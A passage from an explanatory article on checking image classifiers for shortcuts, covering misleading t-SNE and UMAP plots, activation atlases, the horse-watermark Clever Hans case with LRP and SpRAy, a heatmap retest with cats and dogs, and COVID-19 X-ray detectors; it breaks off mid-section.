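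Using this property, Bergam and colleagues proved that any clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. They built such a dataset to mimic one of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original. The new dataset kept the order of each point's neighbours in the original data, from nearest to farthest, so the groups in the plot corresponded to something in the data. But the wide gaps between the groups did not show how distinct they were.

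The method can also hide structure. In one experiment, t-SNE correctly showed 400 points in 2,000 dimensions as two clusters, but adding a single point at the centre made the clusters disappear from the plot. In so many dimensions, the central point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them together. The PCA plot hardly changed. This deliberate attack also worked on real embeddings. Adding 220 such points to a language model's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles could halve a standard measure of how well the clusters in the plot matched the articles' topics.

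t-SNE can also hide unusual inputs. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot can't show any point as an extreme outlier, however far it lies from the rest of the data. When they plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. A few scans from a faulty machine could similarly look unremarkable in a t-SNE plot.

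### UMAP and repeated runs

UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then lays the points out on the plane and repeatedly pulls linked points together while pushing randomly chosen ones apart. Like t-SNE, it mainly preserves neighbourhoods and has similar weaknesses. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP also plotted their impostor dataset much like the original, though adding a single point disturbed the plot less than it did with t-SNE.

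Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, give two simple examples of misleading UMAP plots. They plotted a flat sheet of points in three dimensions, then the same sheet with a line of points sticking out of it. PCA showed the difference, but the UMAP plot stayed much the same. They also plotted a rolled-up sheet before and after adding 10 or 20 points on its surface. The added points did not change the sheet's shape or the PCA plot, but the UMAP plot changed considerably. They conjecture that inputs close together in a UMAP plot must share many neighbours in the original data, and support this with experiments but do not prove it.

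Both UMAP and t-SNE involve chance, so a new run can give a different picture. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. The plots varied a lot for some datasets, and for one the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. A plain three-dimensional cloud with no clusters gave almost identical plots each time, but they all showed the same false pattern of dense and sparse areas.

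Rerunning UMAP can expose an unstable cluster, but a cluster that appears every time may still be an artefact. Nylund and colleagues suggest running UMAP repeatedly, adding a little random noise to the data or leaving out some of the points each time, and plotting each point's median position across the runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without greatly affecting the average quality of the plots.

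### Following images from layer to layer

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used t-SNE to compare layers before and after training. They scored how well each plot separated the classes by the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the last hidden layer scored 98.4% after training. Most of that separation was present before training, since the same layer scored 83.8% with random weights and a plot of the raw pixels scored 89.1%.

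Plotting the untrained network is an easy check, much like randomising the weights to test a heatmap. The result was very different for digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, where the untrained network scored only 20.9%. After training, the first hidden layer scored 52.8% and the last 67%, so in this case the plots show something the network learned.

In a more accurate convolutional network, the house numbers unexpectedly formed two clusters for each digit. The researchers looked at the images and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They suspected that this difference made the task needlessly hard. To test this, they replaced each image with a picture of its edges, where dark and light digits look alike, and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 0.65 percentage points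 from 93.76% for the convolutional network, and by 3.96 points from 77.38% for a simpler network.

The experiment supports their reading of the clusters, but it doesn't show that the original networks' answers depended on whether a digit was dark or light. Showing that would require inverting the brightness of an image and running the original network again. The edge pictures also removed differences in colour and lighting, which could explain part of the gain.

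Hoyt and Owen followed test images through two deeper networks. The first classified small greyscale images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. In its t-SNE plots, trousers were separate from the other classes by layer 17 of 177. Sandals separated from the other footwear by layer 69, and trainers from ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses separated only near the last layer.

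The second network started from random weights and classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its plots showed no separate groups at layer 18 and overlapping groups at layer 30. Cats and dogs were still joined at layer 56, the last layer plotted before the output. They formed separate clusters in the output, but some cats lay at one end of the dog cluster. The network had classified these cats as dogs with high confidence.

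The overlap in the plot of layer 30 is misleading, because most of the information needed to tell the classes apart was already available at that layer. When Hoyt and Owen trained a probe on each layer, accuracy on test images hardly improved after layer 30. Rauber and colleagues likewise warn that poor separation in a plot doesn't necessarily mean that the classes are hard to tell apart.

The clothing network's treatment of bags is closer to what a validator would look for. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two clusters, one of purses with a handle well above the bag and the other of bags with no strap or with a strap close to the body. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and merged by the end. Both kinds of bag had the same label, so training had never rewarded the network for distinguishing them.

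A tag could split the scans of one disease in the same way, and a validator who plotted only the penultimate layer would miss it. Even if the clusters had merged by that layer, the network could still be using the tag. When Hoyt and Owen measured the bags along the direction in which they varied most, they still found two groups in the last layer, almost touching. The same technique separated flat sandals from high-heeled ones in the middle layers, although t-SNE had not shown two groups in any layer.

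### Picking out the bad digit classifier

Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP plots of a layer to check that a network is extracting the right features. The reasoning is that a network that has learned to tell classes apart should embed them in different places, so a good network should produce well-separated clusters and a bad one shouldn't.

To challenge this, they trained a network on MNIST digits at a deliberately slow rate and plotted its last convolutional layer at four points during training. The network was more than 90% accurate at three of these points and about 70% at the other. They arranged the plots in four columns, with UMAP above t-SNE, and asked colleagues which column came from the least accurate network. The colleagues got it right about half the time.

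This test was very informal and takes up a few sentences in an appendix. Draganov and Dohn don't report how many people took part or how they asked the question, and they used only one network design and one dataset. Random guesses would have been right a quarter of the time, so the colleagues may have got some information from the plots. But if only ten people took part, there was about an 8% chance that at least five would guess correctly by luck.

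MNIST also makes the task unusually hard, since Rauber and colleagues found fairly clean digit clusters even in an untrained network. For their house numbers, however, the more accurate network also had the cleaner plot. Accuracy also depends on the layers after the one plotted, so the bad network may have had a good embedding that its final layers did not yet use well. The result still shows that one cannot always recognise a bad network from its plot, but it gives little indication of how often people would be fooled in practice.

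A network that relies on a shortcut is harder to spot, because it can have high accuracy and a clean plot. Suppose the invented hospital's model relies only on the tag, and its embeddings form one cluster of 500 tagged scans and another of 500 untagged ones. The tagged cluster contains 450 diseased patients and 50 healthy ones, and the untagged cluster has the opposite mix. If the points are coloured by diagnosis, each cluster is 90% one colour, as it would be for a good disease detector that makes a few errors. Each cluster is entirely one colour if the points are coloured by tag instead.

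Colouring the points by a recorded property is more informative than looking for clusters alone, because t-SNE and UMAP don't normally use the labels. If the colours separate clearly, the layer has probably encoded the property, though the output may not depend on it. Researchers have coloured embeddings of chest X-rays by patient group to check this. If nobody has recorded a feature, the validator has to look at what the inputs in a cluster have in common.

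### How to make an activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* presents a way to do this for a million images at once. It replaces the dots of a projection with small synthetic pictures of what the network responds to in each part of the plot. The technique that makes these pictures, feature visualisation, runs a network in reverse. It starts with a target list of activations and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image until the network's own activations resemble the target. In the atlas, the adjustment increases

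$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n},$$

where $v$ is the target and $h$ is the list of activations that the image currently produces at one position. This equals $h\cdot v$ multiplied by the $n$-th power of the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It therefore favours images whose activations have the right proportions over images that merely produce large activations.

Carter and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, in these steps:

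1. They ran one million training photographs through the network. From each they kept the activations of one layer at a single random position, avoiding the edges. Each photograph gave a list of up to several hundred numbers.
2. They used UMAP to lay out the million lists on a plane.
3. They drew a grid over the layout and averaged the lists in each cell.
4. They turned each average into a picture by feature visualisation. In some versions, cells with more points get larger pictures.
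5. They labelled each cell with the class it most supports. To estimate this, they multiplied the activations by the gradient of each class score, much as Grad-CAM does, and averaged the results over the cell.

In an early layer, the pictures show mostly textures and simple patterns. In a middle layer, one region of the map shows animal heads, followed further down by fur, legs and feet, bare ground, and finally water. Pictures in the later layers are closer to whole classes. For example, a middle layer has separate pictures of sand and water, both of which support the class "sandbar", while the last layer shows them together in one picture.

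The map also shows associations between classes and backgrounds. Cells that depict only water support "starfish" and "sea lion", much like the network that recognised cows by their grass. But the labels are computed from gradients, and except in the last layer they only approximate the effect on the class score. They suggest that water raises the score for "sea lion", but they don't show how often it determines the network's prediction.

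The atlas can easily miss a small or rare feature. A tag in the corner of a scan would be hard to detect, for example, because the sampling avoids the edges. Averaging can also hide a few unusual activations among many ordinary ones in the same cell. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong grid size can conceal important features, and that the layout depends on the settings of UMAP or t-SNE. The atlases of two layers or two similar networks are also hard to compare, because the same feature may appear in a different place in each.

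### Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale

To find what distinguishes two similar classes, Carter and colleagues selected the activations that contributed strongly to either one. They arranged these from left to right by how much more they supported one class than the other, and used t-SNE to place similar activations at similar heights. They then looked for pictures that seemed out of place, and tested three of the associations by pasting patches into photographs:

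| Starting class | Other class | What they noticed on the other class's side | What they pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Scuba diver | A round, shiny metal object that also strongly supports "steam locomotive" | Something resembling that object |
| Grey whale | Great white shark | A pattern that also supports "baseball" | A baseball |
| Frying pan | Wok | Noodles | Noodles |

Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and adding a larger one changed it to "baseball". Carter and colleagues think that the network uses the same detector for a ball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. It also seems to use its detector for steam locomotives to find a diver's air tanks. The noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less, which fits their position nearer the middle of the map.

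Single examples could be flukes, so the researchers also tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the starting class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two photographs out of five. This rose to about one in two when the researchers chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph. A patch might also work just by covering part of the object, so they compared the patches with patches of random noise.

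These interventions, which tested a specific and surprising prediction, are much stronger evidence than the map itself. Almost any object pasted over a whale might confuse a network, but there is no obvious reason for a baseball to make it answer "great white shark" unless it uses similar features for baseballs and sharks.

Only the noodles are clearly a spurious feature in the usual sense. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, so noodles would have predicted the label "wok". Sharks rarely appear with baseballs, and the network probably confuses the two because they share a visual pattern. The noodles are also more likely to cause errors in ordinary use, since people cook noodles in frying pans, while few photographs of whales contain a baseball.

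The success rates don't show how common such associations are. The researchers chose the patches by hand after studying the map, tested only one network, and note that many pairs of classes reveal no working patch. They expect a more systematic search to find such patches more effectively. Still, the atlas gave them the idea of adding a baseball to an image of a whale.

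## The watermark on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe an image classifier that recognised some horses by a copyright watermark in the corner of the picture. This is the best-known case of a heatmap exposing a shortcut, and here too the decisive evidence came from pasting an object into a photograph. The researchers were comparing two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes.

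One model was a deep convolutional network, trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. It describes small patches of a photograph by their edges and measures how these patches differ from a vocabulary of 256 typical ones. It then averages the results within eight regions of the photograph and computes a weighted sum for each kind of object.

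The Fisher vector classifier, not the deep network, relied on the watermark. Retellings tend not to specify which model it was. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute where Lapuschkin worked, refers only to "a state-of-the-art machine learning model". BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, which is mostly about neural networks, mentions "an image classifier", so a reader could easily assume the classifier was a neural network.

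The test scores did not reveal the problem, and a validator relying on them would have suspected the sheep class before the horse class. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. For horses, it was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network. For sheep, it was 49.58% and 74.04%.

### How LRP divides up a score

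The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's score among the pixels by working backwards one layer at a time. Let $x_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ its contribution to that unit. Each unit $j$ has a share $R_j$ of the score, called its relevance, which LRP passes back in proportion to the contributions:

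$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j.$$

Leaving aside constant terms, every layer's relevances add up to the score.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, a watermark pixel with a value of 1 and a horse pixel with a value of 2. The first of two hidden units computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the second computes −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3. The score is twice the first plus the second, or 13. Working backwards from the score, we assign the first hidden unit a relevance of 10 and the second a relevance of 3. The watermark pixel contributed 3 of the first unit's 5, so it gets 6 of the 10. It contributed −1 of the second unit's 3, so it gets −1 of the 3, for a total of 5. The horse pixel gets 4 from each hidden unit, for a total of 8, and the two totals add up to the score of 13.

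A plain gradient heatmap would rank the watermark pixel above the horse pixel, because the score rises by 5 for each unit added to the watermark pixel and by only 4 for each unit added to the horse pixel. LRP ranks the horse pixel first because, in a network of ReLU units without constants, the simple rule amounts to multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value.

The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, a paper by several of the same researchers, describe two variants that avoid this. LRP-ε moves the denominator slightly away from zero, which loses a little relevance. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately:

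$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j,$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts. With α = 2 and β = 1, the second hidden unit in the example would pass back −3 to the watermark and 6 to the horse, instead of −1 and 4.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ with these values for the deep network. For the Fisher vector classifier, they used LRP-ε down to the patches and then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser. Bach and colleagues had already checked that such heatmaps were related to the classifier's output by replacing regions of a photograph with random content. The score fell faster when they started with the most relevant regions than when they chose regions at random.

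### Erasing the watermark and adding it to a car

For some horse photographs, the deep network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag from an online collection of horse pictures. The researchers checked the dataset and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs. They said nobody had noticed the tags, even though researchers had used the benchmark for years.

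They then erased the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The bright area in the corner of its heatmap disappeared and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's output and heatmap hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag, the classifier detected one. The meadow can't explain this, because it was in both versions of the picture.

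These edits are direct evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but only in the edited pictures. A comparison across the test set suggests that it relied on the tag more generally. It detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the deep network's detection rate differed little between the two. If tagged photographs were easier for some other reason, the deep network would probably have done better on them too.

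Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher vector classifier averages patches separately within each region of the picture, so it can easily learn to associate something in one region with a particular label. It was also trained only on PASCAL VOC, which is small and not very varied. The deep network was first trained on the much larger ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, so it had already learned useful features for recognising horses before it was trained on any of the tagged photographs.

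The heatmaps also suggested that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them. Boats and people that blocked the view of the water counted as evidence against "boat". Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as an aeroplane, while the deep network's heatmap still showed evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The shipwreck photograph is weaker evidence than the edited car, because it differs from an ordinary boat photograph in more ways than the missing water.

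### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

Looking through heatmaps one at a time isn't practical for a large dataset. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts them into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of one class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size, in this case 20 by 20 cells.
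3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, meaning those with the most similar values in the same cells.
4. Estimate from the links how many groups there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Optionally, plot the heatmaps with t-SNE to see the groups.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has a row and a column for each heatmap. The diagonal holds the number of links each heatmap has, and every linked pair has an entry of −1. The matrix has eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, and each is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second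 still points to two groups. The researchers used a rescaled version of the matrix and looked for the same kind of jump.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horses. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other features of show jumping. The other two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves. Clustering the photographs would therefore have missed the watermark, which covers very few pixels.

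The watermark probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, and a tag at the bottom of a portrait photograph occupies different cells from one at the bottom of a landscape photograph. A spurious feature that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

Splitting a test set into photographs with and without hurdles can mislead about whether a model relies on the hurdles. Both models detected more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but the deep network's heatmaps marked the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. The researchers concluded that it did better on these photographs because they show a horse in mid-jump from the front. They did not erase the hurdles to check, so this conclusion depends on trusting the heatmaps.

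SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. This network needs square pictures, so the researchers had padded the shorter side of each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes in flight, this usually added bands of plain blue at the top and bottom. A small group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted these bands. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they checked the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

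To test it, they made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edges, cropping it, or filling the bands with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, noise the most and sky blue the least. In photographs without aeroplanes, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network had therefore learned to use a feature that the researchers had introduced, though they judged that it didn't depend mainly on this feature to recognise aeroplanes.

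### A retest with cats and dogs

In the horse case, the heatmap highlighted the watermark, and the edits showed that the classifier relied on it. But that reliance may not be why the heatmap highlighted it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a pale logo with sharp edges might show up in a heatmap anyway.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent white logo with some text appeared near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three. The average AUROCs were:

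| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer predicted the label. AUROC fell less on unmarked pictures because it depends only on how a model ranks the pictures. In the balanced test set, half the cats and half the dogs have the watermark, which pushes them towards "dog" and can rank marked cats above unmarked dogs. The watermark can't distort the ranking in this way when no picture has one.

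Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps of each test picture with and without the watermark. They used LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, integrated gradients, the closely related Gradient SHAP, and deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to trace activations back to pixels. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 1 means the area got no special emphasis. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the picture's total importance.

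Averaged over cats and dogs, the ratios for pictures with the watermark were:

| Training data | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No watermark | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Clark and colleagues summarise this as about twice the average importance in all three settings. The ratios are highest for networks that had never seen the watermark. If the heatmaps mainly reflected what the networks had learned about the label, the ratios should be high in the first row and close to 1 in the others. Without the watermark, the same area had ratios of about 1.0 to 1.2 in every setting. This is also surprising for the confounded networks, because the watermark was always in the same place, so a blank area there was as good a clue to "cat" as a watermark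 was to "dog".

The high ratios in the last row are only partly false alarms, because the watermark did affect the outputs of networks trained without it. These networks ranked pictures somewhat worse when some had a watermark, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the balanced set and 0.90 on unmarked pictures. The networks trained on balanced data are a clearer case of a false alarm. Their AUROC was 0.89 on all three test sets, so the watermark hardly affected how they ranked pictures, yet four of the five methods gave it about 1.7 times the average importance.

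The presence of the watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% or 3%, although the ratios were slightly higher for the confounded networks with every method.

The 3% figure somewhat understates how much training affects the heatmaps a validator would care about, because it includes pictures without the watermark, whose heatmaps barely differed between the two settings. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that, among marked pictures alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 10% to 20% of the variation. This difference is real, but the ratios still overlap so much that a validator would often guess wrong from a single heatmap. Comparing averages over many pictures would work better,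 but it requires a similar network trained on balanced data. Validators rarely have one, and if they did, they could compare the networks' outputs directly.

### Brightness and edges

To see what the heatmaps were responding to, Clark and colleagues compared them with two pictures made without a network. The first was the output of a Laplace filter, which marks edges by adding up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracting four times the pixel itself. It gave the watermark a ratio of 1.7, the same as LRP in the balanced setting. The second was the photograph's pixel values, which gave a ratio of 1.4. Adebayo and colleagues had noticed that heatmaps of networks with random weights also resemble the output of edge detectors.

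The researchers then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the brightest. Inverting the values preserves all the information in a picture, and networks trained on the inverted pictures performed almost identically. But integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present, in both the confounded and balanced settings. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, like the Laplace filter, still gave the area more importance.

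Multiplying by the pixel's value can explain this reversal. Suppose a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9 and a network multiplies it by 2, so it contributes 1.8 to the score. With inverted colours, the same pixel has a value of 0.1. A second network that multiplies this value by −2 and adds a constant of 2 also gets 1.8, but the pixel's own contribution is now −0.2. The pixel's importance has shrunk in magnitude from 1.8 to 0.2, although the two networks treat the picture identically.

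Inverting the colours can therefore hide a real shortcut. The networks trained on inverted, confounded pictures relied on the watermark about as much as before, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced data. A validator using one of the three methods that reversed would have seen a relatively dark patch over the watermark.

A second experiment found a similar effect for the brightness of a whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and encoded each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data.

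Darkness was as good a clue to "animal" as brightness was to "vehicle", so heatmaps that reflected what the networks had learned should have given lightness similar importance in dark and bright pictures. But four of the methods gave it more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. Only deconvolution behaved as a useful method should. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures when the network had trained on confounded data, but not otherwise. In the watermark experiment, however, deconvolution was no better than the others at telling confounded networks from balanced ones.

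### Features that a network uses to cancel noise

A heatmap can also highlight a watermark because the network has learned to cancel it out. The watermark is then a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical connection with the label but helps the model remove noise from another input that is related to it.

Suppose one pixel shows part of an animal and has a value of 2, which is the evidence the network needs, and another shows empty background and has a value of 0. A watermark adds 3 to both. A good network subtracts the background pixel from the animal pixel, so its score is 2 − 0 = 2 without the watermark and 5 − 3 = 2 with it. Although the score stays the same, the two pixels' LRP relevances change from 2 and 0 to 5 and −3. A validator might see the background pixel highlighted in the heatmap and retrain the network to ignore it. The network would then compute 5 instead of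 2 whenever there was a watermark, so the retraining would have made the score depend on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues thought this might happen in their balanced networks, since cancelling the watermark would help these networks classify the images. If suppression were the main cause of the bright heatmaps, the balanced networks should have had higher ratios than the networks that had never seen a watermark, but their ratios were lower. Suppression may still contribute, and the researchers cite earlier theoretical and experimental work in which heatmap methods gave importance to suppressors. They also argue that suppression undermines the usual way of validating heatmaps, which is to disturb the pixels marked as most important and see how far the model's performance drops. In the example, changing only the background pixel would change the score, so a heatmap that marked this pixel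 would do well on the test. Bach and colleagues used this kind of test to check the Fisher vector heatmaps.

However, changing a single pixel is different from adding the whole watermark, which changes both pixels at once and leaves the score at 2. To find out whether a network relies on a watermark, a validator should add or remove all of it, not just the part the heatmap highlights.

### How far the retest reaches

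Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every importance score because they wanted to measure importance regardless of which class it favoured. This discards information that might have separated the networks. In the suppressor example, the relevances of 5 and −3 add up to 2, the same total as without the watermark, but their absolute values add up to 8. Leaving aside constants and the small losses in LRP-ε, LRP's relevances add up to the score, so if a watermark doesn't change the score, its effects on the signed heatmap must cancel out across the picture. The experiment did not test whether a person could recognise this by looking at a signed heatmap.

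The results also cover only five methods and small networks with three convolutional layers. They don't include Grad-CAM or LayerCAM, which weight a layer's activations instead of pixel values. These two methods might favour whatever activates the layer strongly, but testing this would need a separate experiment. Clark and colleagues left each method at its default settings. Some of LRP's developers have proposed tuning these settings on images where the right answer is known, but Clark and colleagues object that validators usually don't have such images in practice.

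The horse photographs provide some evidence that heatmaps don't always highlight a conspicuous watermark. The deep network received the same pictures with the same tag, but its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The comparison is imperfect because the heatmaps for the two models used different LRP rules, and the deep network received smaller versions of the photographs, in which the tag may have been hard to make out. Clark and colleagues describe their LRP settings as the ones that revealed the watermark in 2019. This is not quite right for LRP-αβ, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had used those settings on the deep network, which did not rely on the watermark.

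None of this affects the case against the Fisher vector classifier, which doesn't depend on the heatmaps, because erasing the tag and adding it to the car changed the classifier's answers. Clark and colleagues also changed the pictures and measured performance to show that their own networks relied on the watermark. The retest does weaken conclusions that depend on heatmaps alone, such as the claim that the deep network ignored the hurdles. Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining other apparent successes, including medical ones, since brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the tissue around them.

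SpRAy could be especially prone to false alarms of this kind. If heatmaps highlight a conspicuous mark that the network ignores, and the mark always appears in the same place, the heatmaps will resemble one another and probably form a group. In the invented hospital, SpRAy might group all the tagged scans together whether or not the model used the tag.

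## COVID-19 detectors and masked medical scans

Printed markers near the edge of the image also affected networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that such networks performed very well. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and used heatmaps, generated images and edited scans to find out what the networks relied on.

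### A separate source for each diagnosis

COVID-19 was new and X-rays of patients who had it were scarce, so developers often took their positive scans from one source and their negative scans from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, taking positive scans from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative scans from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

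They call this near "worst-case" confounding, because any systematic difference between the two sources also separates the sick from the healthy. In the invented hospital, the tag didn't match the disease on 10% of the scans, so a validator who suspected the tag could test the model on those. When each diagnosis has its own source, no such scans exist, and a network that recognised only the source would get a perfect score on held-out scans. Training methods that force a network to ignore the source don't help either, because the network then can't distinguish the diagnoses.

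The researchers therefore tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative scans came from two related collections. The AUROC fell from 0.992 on held-out scans from the original sources to 0.76 on the Spanish scans. Because they expected the Spanish data to be less confounded, they also trained networks on it and tested them on the original sources. The AUROC fell similarly, from 0.995 on held-out Spanish scans to 0.70 on the original sources. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, and these differences may have been enough for the networks to identify a scan's source.

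DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop, from 0.992 to 0.76, as a loss of half the performance. This is about right if performance is measured from chance (0.5), since the margin above chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked, announced that "accuracy" had halved, which would be a different and much worse result.

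A drop in performance on outside data doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, so the researchers tested two other explanations. The network might have been too complex and picked up details that a simpler one would have missed, but simpler networks had the same gap. The labels might also have meant different things. Scans printed in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs might look normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish scans as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A shortcut is therefore the most likely explanation, but these tests don't identify it.

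### Heatmaps, generated X-rays and swapped markers

To find candidates, the researchers made heatmaps with expected gradients, an extension of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, in this case COVID-negative scans from the training data. The importance of pixel $i$ in scan $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

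where $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ a randomly chosen baseline scan and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1. One advantage of real scans as baselines is that a missing marker can receive importance too, because $x_i$ differs from $x_i'$ wherever the baseline scan has a marker and the scan under inspection doesn't.

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters labeling left and right, which had a different style in each source, or arrows and other annotations that appeared only in GitHub-COVID. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. On one positive scan, the heatmap highlighted only the diaphragm.

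DeGrave and colleagues prefer this type of heatmap because it provably gives no importance to pixels that have no effect on the output. However, this guarantee applies to single pixels, so a watermark that the network has learned to cancel out, like the one in the suppressor example, can still be bright in the heatmap. The heatmaps were good evidence about where to look, but not enough to establish whether the networks relied on the markers.

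To see how the two sources differed, the researchers next used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate convincing images by training against a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In their version, one generator, $G$, turned negative scans into scans that looked positive, and another, $F$, did the reverse. Training also penalised the difference between $F(G(x))$ and the original scan $x$, which discourages the generators from changing the rest of the scan.

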